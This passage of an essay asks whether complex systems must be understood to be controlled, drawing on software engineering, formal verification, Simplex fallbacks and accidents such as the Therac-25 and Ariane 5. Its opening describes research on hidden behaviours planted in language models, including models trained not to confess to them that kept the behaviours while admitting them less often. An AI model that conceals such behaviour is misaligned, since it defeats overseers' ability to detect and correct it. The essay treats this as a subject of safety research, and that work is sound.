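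These results also may not apply to flaws that nobody planted. Narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, so planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that develop during ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that the results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the model.

Finding a flaw is also only the first step towards correcting it. Developers who discover a secret loyalty in a model still have to train it out, then check whether it is gone or only harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately made hidden behaviours harder to detect by training models not to confess to them. The models then admitted to the behaviours much less often, but still had them.

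## How software engineers control systems that no one understands whole

Computer programs soon outgrew what any one person could understand, and engineers found ways to control them that didn't depend on keeping them simple. Many leading figures in computing did recommend simplicity, and the field is the usual example of control through simplicity.

### The case for simple programs

Around 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used simple arithmetic to show why large programs are hard to get right. If a program has *N* parts and each is correct with probability *p*, the probability that the whole program is correct is about *p*^*N*. With 1,000 parts, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that the program has no mistakes is 37 per cent. With 10,000 parts, it is less than 1 in 20,000. Programmers therefore have to be almost certain that every part is correct,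 and Dijkstra thought this was possible only if they gave programs a structure that was easy to reason about. In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, he asked programmers to remember the "strictly limited size" of their own skulls.

Tony Hoare once led a software project that his company abandoned after more than thirty person-years of work. In his 1980 Turing Award lecture, he said that one can make a design so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that it has no obvious faults. He said that reliability requires simplicity, and he warned against using the new programming language Ada, which he thought far too complicated, in nuclear power stations or missiles. Aircraft makers later wrote a great deal of flight software in Ada, including most of the Boeing 777's. This record counts against the idea that critical software needs a simple language, but it does not refute Hoare,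 because Ada had changed by then and many engineers used only a small part of it.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made a narrower argument in 1975. Their principle of "economy of mechanism" is to keep a design as small and simple as possible, and they thought it mattered most for the mechanisms that stop people from reading or changing information without permission. Ordinary use will not reveal a fault that lets an intruder in, because the fault does not interfere with that use. Finding such faults requires inspecting the mechanism line by line, which is practical only if it is small. This is a reason to simplify the part of a system that enforces the limits, but the rest can be complicated.

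A programming guide on Linuxtopia sets a stricter standard, which hardly any large program meets. It calls software simple only if a person can reason about all the potential cases "without strain".

### Growth in flight software

NASA had good reason to follow Hoare's advice, since it can rarely repair a spacecraft after launch, but its software grew anyway. *NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (Dvorak, 2009) reports that in some areas of the agency flight software was growing tenfold every ten years. Software in military aircraft had also grown. The F-4A fighter had 1,000 lines of code and the F-22 had 1.7 million. Between 1960 and 2000, the share of a pilot's functions that software provided rose from 8 to 80 per cent.

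The study defines complexity as how hard something is to understand or verify. It attributes the growth in complexity partly to more ambitious missions and partly to the fact that engineers can add a function to software more easily than to hardware. Dvorak calls flight software a spacecraft's "complexity sponge". Some of the complexity served no purpose. Engineers wrote requirements without giving a reason for them, or bought commercial software with features they did not need but still had to test.

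Leaving something out of a program to keep it simple can make the whole system more complicated to operate. NASA's managers often decided not to fix a fault or add a function because the spacecraft's operators could work around the problem. The operators then had to remember each workaround for the rest of the mission, and every new one made a mistake more likely.

According to Dvorak, an exceptionally good development process can reduce faults to about one in 10,000 lines, which still leaves 100 in a program of a million lines. The study recommends removing needless complexity, but for the remaining faults it recommends measures that don't make the software simpler. These are random testing, automatic protection against software failures as well as hardware failures, and barriers that stop one fault from combining with others. Dvorak also recalls that experts at a 1968 NATO conference spoke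 of a "software crisis". Over the next forty years, engineers learned to build systems a thousand times as large. NASA commissioned the study because software had caused problems in several missions, so complexity was clearly doing harm, but engineers could still control most of this growing body of software.

### Hidden interiors, tests and the chance to go back

In 1972 David Parnas described the method that did most to make such growth possible. His example was a program that makes an index. It takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and sorts the results alphabetically. A programmer could give each step its own module, with one to read the lines, another to rotate them, and so on. Parnas preferred to have each module hide one design decision from the others, such as how the computer stores the lines. Changing the storage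 method would then mean changing only one module, rather than every module as in the first design.

Each module hides its interior, and other modules use it only through an interface, a short description of the requests it accepts and the results it returns. A programmer then needs to know only one module and its neighbours' interfaces. Understanding of the system is spread over many people, and some of it may be lost when they leave the company. Even then, the system can keep working as long as the interfaces still describe the modules correctly. Interfaces also have a drawback. Conrad argued that when designers of any programmable system restrict how its parts interact, they give up whatever the excluded interactions could have done.

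An interface description may be wrong or incomplete, so engineers also test the modules separately and together. Then they release a change in stages. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and an update makes one request in 1,000 fail. If the company first sends 1 per cent of requests to the new version, about 100 will fail on the first day, instead of the 10,000 that would fail if everyone got the update at once. If almost none failed before, the engineers will notice and can roll back to the old version.

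Engineers can roll back a failed update without knowing why it failed. This is feedback control, so it works only if someone can measure the failure and the system survives it. A rollback cannot recover private data that the update has already published, or save a spacecraft that crashes before anyone can send a command.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a way to prevent harm instead of reversing it. He called the idea "using simplicity to control complexity" in a 2001 paper, and the design itself is called Simplex. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces it with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify. The other is slow and verified. They work together as follows:

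1. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, delete or alter any.
2. When it finishes, a verified check goes through the list once to see whether the items are in order.
3. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list.

The result is always correct, whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that even a person could take the fast program's place. The first rule also prevents a program from "sorting" a list by returning an empty one, as the evolved program did.

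Results often can't be checked this way when software controls a physical machine, because nobody can tell whether a particular steering command is the best one. Simplex therefore checks only whether a simple fallback controller could still recover if the command went ahead. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a high-performance controller, a fallback controller that can guarantee safety, and a decision module that switches between them in both directions.

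Suppose that a self-driving car is moving at 10 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it can speed up by at most 3, and the decision module checks it ten times a second. Each check could go like this:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module calculates the worst that could happen before the next check. At full acceleration, the car would travel 1.0 metre and reach 10.3 metres a second.
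3. It adds the distance in which the fallback could stop the car from that speed, which is 10.6 metres.
4. If the obstacle is more than 11.6 metres away, the car carries out the command. If not, the fallback brakes.
5. Once the car is safely away from the boundary, the complex controller can take over again.

To use Simplex, engineers have to understand the brakes, the car's maximum acceleration, the sensors, the boundary calculation and the switch. They do not have to understand how the complex controller, which could be a neural network with billions of parameters, chooses its commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that Simplex is meant to limit a learned controller's authority without trying to make the controller fully verifiable. Like the judge that Melo and colleagues proposed for screening an AI model's outputs, Simplex is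 a counterexample to the claim that engineers must fully understand a system to control it, where the limits are easy to define.

According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch, that the simple controller always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have allowed for. His practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. Sha counts the secondary controller as simple because it is mature and well understood. He measures complexity by the number of states that engineers still have to check, so a long program can count as simple if somebody has already verified it.

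Why not use several complex controllers and let them vote? Slides from the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's, compare the options with a formula for the chance that a program works without failure for *t* years:

reliability = e^(−*kCt*/*E*)

Here *C* is the program's complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant. If one program built with the whole budget fails once in ten years on average, it has a 90 per cent chance of getting through its first year. If three teams instead each write a version with a third of the budget, and the majority decides, the chance falls to 83 per cent. If half the budget goes to one complex program and half to a backup one-tenth as complex, the chance that at least one of them works all year is 99.6 per cent. These figures assume that the programs fail independently and that the switch between the main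 program and the backup never fails. The formula is also a simple one, based on two common observations, that complexity causes faults and that the last faults are the hardest to find. But it shows why adding a backup that does less can improve reliability more than adding another full version.

Sensors are a weak point. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory whose model cars sometimes collided because the vision system got their positions wrong. A switch that relied on those positions would have been wrong too. In Crenshaw's Simplex version, the vision system also reported how uncertain each position was, and a car stopped if the uncertainty was too high. The system then reported the cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time.

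Simplex also reduces performance, because the complex controller can act freely only where the fallback is sure to recover. If the road might be icy and the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, the boundary in the example moves from 11.6 to 27.5 metres. A car that cannot detect ice has to keep the longer distance in all weather. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this loss for mobile robots by giving them several fallback controllers and recalculating the boundary as circumstances change. In their tests, the design kept a robot safe both when they introduced faults and when its main controller had learned by imitation. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. Better knowledge of the surroundings thus gave the complex controller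 more freedom without anyone understanding it better.

Some machines have no safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but a surgical robot may harm the patient by stopping halfway through an operation. It may also be impossible to calculate the boundary between safe and unsafe operation. Sha mentions pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient, who is part of the system, but engineers can limit the dose. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close a conversation is to doing harm.

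### Proofs too long to read

Simplex depends on a few components that have to work, and formal verification can provide strong evidence that they do. Rice's theorem rules out a method that would verify every program, but people can still prove things about a particular one. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the central part of an operating system that determines what other programs can do with the machine. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) lists its size as about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that the C code does what its specification requires.

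The proof connects descriptions of the kernel at different levels of detail. The most abstract description states what each operation does, and the most detailed is the code itself. At each level, the proof shows that the more detailed version can do only what the more abstract one allows. Someone who wants to know what an operation will do can therefore read the most abstract description instead of the code.

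*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of C. Other accounts give different figures because they count different work. *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) gives about 11 person-years for the seL4 proof alone. The figure of 20 also covers general tools that the developers had to build first, and a figure of 22 covers writing the kernel as well.

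The developers could manage the proof only because the kernel was small. They left device drivers and other complicated components outside the kernel and did not verify them. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, reports that the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification. By that rule, dividing a specification into ten equal and independent parts reduces the total work to a tenth, because each part needs only a hundredth of the original effort. To make verification easier, the operating system therefore consists of small modules with narrow interfaces, and seL4 enforces the boundaries between them.

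A verified kernel can also confine unverified software. In a test for DARPA, the American military's research agency, hackers started with full control of one compartment of an unmanned helicopter's computer, but they could not get out of it to disrupt the flight.

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Claude turned such tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems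 guarantee that 239 of these test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could never cover them all.

While working on the proofs, Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and some of the programs had to be fixed before the theorems were true. The proofs are about the compiled code that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

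No one will read these proofs. Smith (2026) puts their length at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and Keles (2026) puts it at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Reading even 180 million lines, at one line a second for eight hours a day, would take a person about 25 working years.

Engineers do not need to read formal proofs, because a program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the system will have to try again. The checker is small, people have verified it, and it doesn't have to grow with the proof. In September 2026, the checker for the language Lean accepted a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had written in 11 days (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). People still have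 to understand the statement that the proof establishes.

### Where a proof stops

A proof may be of little use if it proves the wrong statement. The theorems about the 123 libraries rule out crashes but not wrong answers, so a library that turned every photograph black could satisfy them. They also apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and to test programs that do one thing at a time.

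A programmer who writes as kirancodes looked for what the proofs about lean-zip had left out. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a verified program that compresses and decompresses files. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. A compressor and decompressor that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the developers needed others too. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself has compressed, but an attacker can send any file.

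kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes testing the code 105 million times over a weekend, with Claude running the tests. The verified code had no memory errors. But a file of only 156 bytes could crash the program by falsely stating that its contents were enormous. The part that read this number had no proofs at all. The same file exposed a worse fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, it reserved 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If *n* was the largest number a 64-bit computer can hold, the sum rolled over to 23, and the program could then write far beyond the space it had reserved.

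Proofs had removed a whole class of faults from the code they covered, and both remaining faults were outside that code. Knowing this helps someone trying to control a system narrow down which parts still need testing or some other safeguard.

astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, lists what people still have to trust after verification, including the specification, the proof checker, the hardware and the physical surroundings. In 2018, for example, researchers showed that many common processors could leak secrets through tiny differences in timing. A program can be correct in every line and still leak in this way, because its specification describes which results it produces and not how long they take. In *The proof is in the spec*, published in September 2026, Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus of the verification company Runtime Verification write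 that as proofs become cheaper, the bottleneck moves to specifying and modelling the system. Those tasks require people to decide what matters.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to extend this method from software to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach has three parts:

1. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what people are uncertain about.
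2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise affect blood sugar in different patients. The specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stay below one in a million per day. The verifier would have to prove that the system meets this limit for every kind of patient in the model. Doctors would need to understand the world model and the specification, but not the AI system.

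The proposal would also shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to demonstrate that a system above some level of risk or capability is safe before using it, as the builders of other critical infrastructure already do. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI systems with safety guarantees could remain competitive with those without them.

The most serious objection is that the world model may be inaccurate. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that people cannot expect strong proofs about the physical world, because they would need far more accurate models and measurements than they have. For example, an insulin pump that has been proved safe may still endanger a patient who drinks alcohol, which can lower blood sugar, if the model leaves alcohol out. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important, a proof that the risk is one in a million does not establish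 that the real risk is below about 1 per cent. But a simple model can be enough when the safety limit is simple. If a pump physically cannot deliver more than a certain dose, its controller cannot cause an overdose, provided that the dose is harmless for everyone who might use the pump.

The other difficulty is writing the specifications. "Do not let blood sugar fall below this level" is easy to specify, but "do not harm anyone" is not. A general assistant would need a specification for every kind of task that people give it. If developers got one wrong, they might have a valid proof that the system meets it and wrongly believe that the system is safe.

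The proofs of October 2026 are progress on the third part of the proposal, which had seemed to require too many resources to be practical. They concern ordinary programs, not neural networks. This may be enough for many purposes, because an AI system can write an ordinary program and a proof about it, and people can then use the program instead of the AI system. For AI that controls machines directly, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still describes complete verification of realistic systems as infeasible and uses Simplex instead. No comparable advance has yet produced a reliable model of the world outside the computer.

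### Changes that fewer people read

Most software has neither a proof nor a Simplex fallback, and companies rely on tests, on colleagues who review each change, and on being able to undo it. AI has strained these practices by writing code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer completed. By April 2026, AI had written about 90 per cent of them.

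Developers who were active for at least three months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of the increase. When He et al. compared AI users with their coworkers in the same month, they could attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI. If developers had simply split up their work, the pull requests would have gotten smaller, but they did not.

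The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many and could not keep up. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers filled the gap, covering 84 per cent of pull requests by the end of the period. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar trend in the public code of 224 organisations that develop or use AI. By June 2026, people wrote 36 per cent as many comments per line on changes made with AI as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46 per cent as many on changes with no trace of AI.

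At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly. After a change by AI, developers were also no more likely to make a repair than to add a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. One would expect quality to suffer if control depended on people understanding each change.

The reversion count is weaker evidence that the company had its software under control. Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change, and even then they may prefer to fix it with another change. The count therefore omits faults that nobody has found, many that caused an incident before someone repaired them, and code that works today but will be hard to modify in two years. Fewer people were also reading the code, so fewer were in a position to notice problems. The kind of fault that worried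 Saltzer and Schroeder, one that lets an intruder in without disturbing anyone else, would not appear in these figures until an intruder had used it.

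## Accidents in simple and complex systems

Accidents reveal faults that nobody had noticed, and investigators often reconstruct what happened in great detail. If people usually lost control of machines because the machines had become too complex to understand, accident reports should show it.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that they did. He developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, and set it out in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated in 1999). A system has complex interactions, in Perrow's sense, if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly make sense of. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part spreads rapidly to others. His argument runs roughly as follows:

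1. Where interactions are complex, small failures sometimes combine in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. Where coupling is also tight, the effects spread before operators can work out what is happening.
3. Safety devices add parts, and therefore interactions.
4. Such a system will sooner or later have a serious accident, whatever precautions people take.

Perrow concluded that people should not build a system of this kind if an accident would be catastrophic.

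Two reactor accidents are good examples of the third step. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow also points to Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that Perrow considers only one safety measure, redundancy, meaning spare parts and backups. They agree that redundancy often falls short. It protects against independent failures, but many failures are not independent. A Lockheed airliner once lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each of them. Some other measures make a system simpler, such as replacing a dangerous material with a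 harmless one. Others, such as lifeboats, limit the damage from an accident even if no one foresaw its cause.

### Reliable organisations and missing constraints

Another group of researchers studied organisations that seemed to run hazardous systems with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. They attributed this to agreement about safety, constant training, backups, and rules that let even the lowest-ranking sailor abort a landing. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini also reported that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". If this knowledge is why they were safe, it lends some support to the claim that a system must be fully understood to be controlled.

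Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake in time. This may be true, but the argument would be circular if people reclassified complex systems as loosely coupled once they turned out to be safe, because no safe system could then count against Perrow. A fair test would measure complexity and coupling before looking at the accident record.

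Engineers may have to leave many problems unresolved, as they did with the Space Shuttle. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and more than 3,000 waivers that allowed it to fly with known problems. Foam had been falling off its fuel tank for two decades, for reasons engineers did not fully understand, when a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so in this case incomplete understanding went together with poor control. But NASA could still respond without a complete theory of foam loss, by having astronauts on later flights inspect the heat shield before returning to Earth.

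Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, thinks accidents happen because nothing enforces the right constraints on a system's behaviour, which can be true even when no part fails. As the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its legs unfolded and produced false signals of a landing. The software shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs had worked as designed and the software had met its specification, but nothing enforced the constraint that the engines keep running until landing.

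Leveson considers complexity harmful because it makes the necessary constraints harder to identify. But a designer who follows her approach needs to know only which states are dangerous and how to keep the system out of them, not everything the system might do.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer patients made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated these accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, from lawsuits and government documents.

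The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target on a turntable. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The program was already setting the magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds, and because of a coding error it checked for changes only during the first part of that time. Another part of the program registered the correction and moved the turntable to the position for electrons, so the stronger beam reached the patient without the target in its path. He received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the intended 180, and died five months later.

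The screen showed a dose that was too low and the message "Malfunction 54". The manual did not explain the message. The operator was used to harmless interruptions and pressed the key to continue. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and said the machine could not overdose a patient. Three weeks later the same thing happened to a second patient, who also died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the fault at will, and found that it depended on how fast she typed.

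A 1987 accident in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program checked the turntable's position only if a variable was not zero, and it added one to that variable each time a routine ran. The variable was stored in a single byte, which can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The accident occurred when an operator happened to press a button during one of those passes.

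AECL did not understand how its own program behaved, and the operators and hospitals had no way to find out. A simpler program might well have helped, and Leveson and Turner include simple design among the principles that AECL seems to have neglected. But the older Therac-20 contained the same error that caused the Tyler deaths, yet it injured nobody because separate circuits blocked the beam. At the University of Chicago, new students kept blowing its fuses by editing in unusual ways. AECL had left many of these hardware safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The machine with more safety devices was safer, contrary to what Perrow's third step might lead us to expect.

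After AECL added hardware safeguards, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, wrote that nobody could be sure they had found every software fault. But he was confident that the new safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first launch sequence, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one number in the software that measured the rocket's position and movement. Engineers had taken this software from Ariane 4, where it worked well. It converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded this limit.

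The error shut down the computer. An identical backup had already shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer then treated an error report as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that did not exist. Sha's Simplex design guards against this kind of double failure by using a simpler, different backup.

Engineers had known that the conversion might fail. They identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, to save computing time. They thought the other three would stay small enough, which was true on Ariane 4. But the project's partners had agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the software's specification, so nobody tested the software on it. The Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. The X-15's adaptive controller had likewise flown in conditions in which nobody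 had tested it.

Of the four cases, this one supports simplicity most strongly. The calculation that failed had no purpose after lift-off, and on Ariane 5 there was no reason to keep it running at all. On Ariane 4, it had let crews quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. The engineers kept it partly because they did not want to change software that worked. The Inquiry Board recommended that no software function should run during flight unless it is needed. Removing this function would have saved the rocket while leaving the rest of it just as complex.

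### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described the causes in an order that settled its case against the firm. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), they went back nine years:

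1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 programmers moved the part that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded. Without it, Power Peg could not tell when an order was complete, but nobody tested it again.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed a new program that reused the signal for starting Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the program to one of eight servers.
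4. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the eighth server ran Power Peg and kept trading.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new program from the seven servers where it worked, and the old code on those servers then started trading too. Rolling back failed because the servers were still receiving the new signals, which the old software could no longer handle safely.

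No one at Knight knew what Power Peg would do if it started again, and the people watching the losses could not tell where the trades came from. Deleting the unused code would have prevented the accident, as would having a second technician check the servers. A limit on the output would have contained it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading, and the firm ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Such a comparison would have worked even if no one knew Power Peg existed.

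### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both planes had an automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large. According to AirlineRatings, Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s.

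According to the official report on the Lion Air crash, the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), MCAS was "vulnerable to erroneous input" because its design relied on a single sensor (quoted in Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when it didn't need to.

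Boeing's engineers understood what MCAS did with a sensor reading, but they wrongly assumed that pilots could counter it just by pulling back on the control column. According to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, pilots needed to use switches that cut power to the motor. In a simulator, the column became too heavy to move after MCAS had acted twice without correction.

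The pilots knew even less. Euronews (2019) reported that nobody had told them how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction. The day before the first crash, a different crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. They used the switches and landed safely, but did not record this in the log, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew. More knowledge would probably have helped, but it was not always enough. After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about the switches. Ethiopia's preliminary report indicates that the crew in the second crash used them and then could not adjust the aircraft's trim by hand.

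A 737 without MCAS could not have crashed in this way, but Boeing had added the system to make the aircraft handle acceptably. The version that American regulators approved in 2020 is more complicated than the original. It compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too large, and it cannot push the nose down further than a pilot can counter with the control column.

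### Small parts in misjudged surroundings

Each of these accidents depended on a part that an engineer could explain in a few minutes: a one-byte counter, a number conversion, a missing count of shares, or a rule that relied on one sensor. People had misjudged the conditions around the part, such as an operator's typing speed or a new rocket's trajectory. Perrow was therefore right to look at interactions rather than parts, but failing to understand an interaction does not mean it cannot be understood. Hager worked out the Tyler fault within days, and one realistic test would have revealed the fault in Ariane 5.

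Someone who thinks full understanding is necessary could answer that these interactions look simple only because investigators knew where to look. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs. Engineers may be able to understand any one of these interactions but not have time to study them all, and some accidents involve more than two parts. This is a good reason to remove parts that serve no purpose, as Ariane's engineers and Knight's programmers should have done. It is also a reason to add constraints that work whatever the cause of a failure. A circuit that blocks an excessive beam protects the patient from every software error that could produce one, including errors nobody has found.

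The accidents also differ in whose understanding mattered. No one could have saved Ariane 5 in the fraction of a second between the failures of its two units, so only the designers' understanding mattered. In Tyler, the operator could have stopped after the first overdose, without understanding the program, if the screen had shown the true dose.

### Flights that did not crash

Four accidents cannot show how often complexity leads to loss of control, because complex systems that run safely don't get accident reports. The Inquiry Board remarked that reviewers in a programme the size of Ariane 5 catch thousands of problems, but its report is about the one they missed.

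Knowing the outcome also makes causes look more obvious than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events, and those who were told how an event ended thought that ending had been more likely all along. Investigators of the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, defined as things whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Molloy reports that one investigator went further and said the crash would not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent, which is much harder to know. An explanation can also be convincing and wrong. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, replaced it, and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, but four of the six overdoses happened after that.

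Accidents in commercial aviation can be compared with safe operation because airlines count their safe flights as well as their crashes. The International Air Transport Association recorded seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in every 5.8 million. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a flight from 1968 to 1977, compared with one in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. The risk fell by a factor of about 39 while airliners came to depend on far more software.

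These figures show that people can add a great deal of complexity to a hazardous system and still control it better than before. Some of the additions were safety devices, such as computers that warn pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft or a mountain. But better engines, training and weather forecasts account for some of this improvement, so the figures are not evidence that complexity itself made flying safer.

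Perrow's prediction that accidents are inevitable is compatible with this record. If every flight has some chance of crashing, a crash will eventually happen, however small the chance. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one accident can do. Airlines can learn from a crash and keep flying, and much of their present safety comes from having done so repeatedly. A system whose first serious accident could kill millions would need to be far more reliable from the start, and its designers would have no comparable record to learn from.

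## AI systems in use without full understanding

Airliners are complicated, but people wrote their software and can usually say what each part is for. Nobody can do the same for the inside of a large neural network. Its developers choose a layout, training data and a measure of error. A training program then adjusts up to billions of numbers, a little at a time, to reduce the error. This works just as well if none of the numbers means anything a person could put into words. Developers can therefore list every multiplication a network performs without knowing why the multiplications produce a good answer. Anthropic's interpretability research site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

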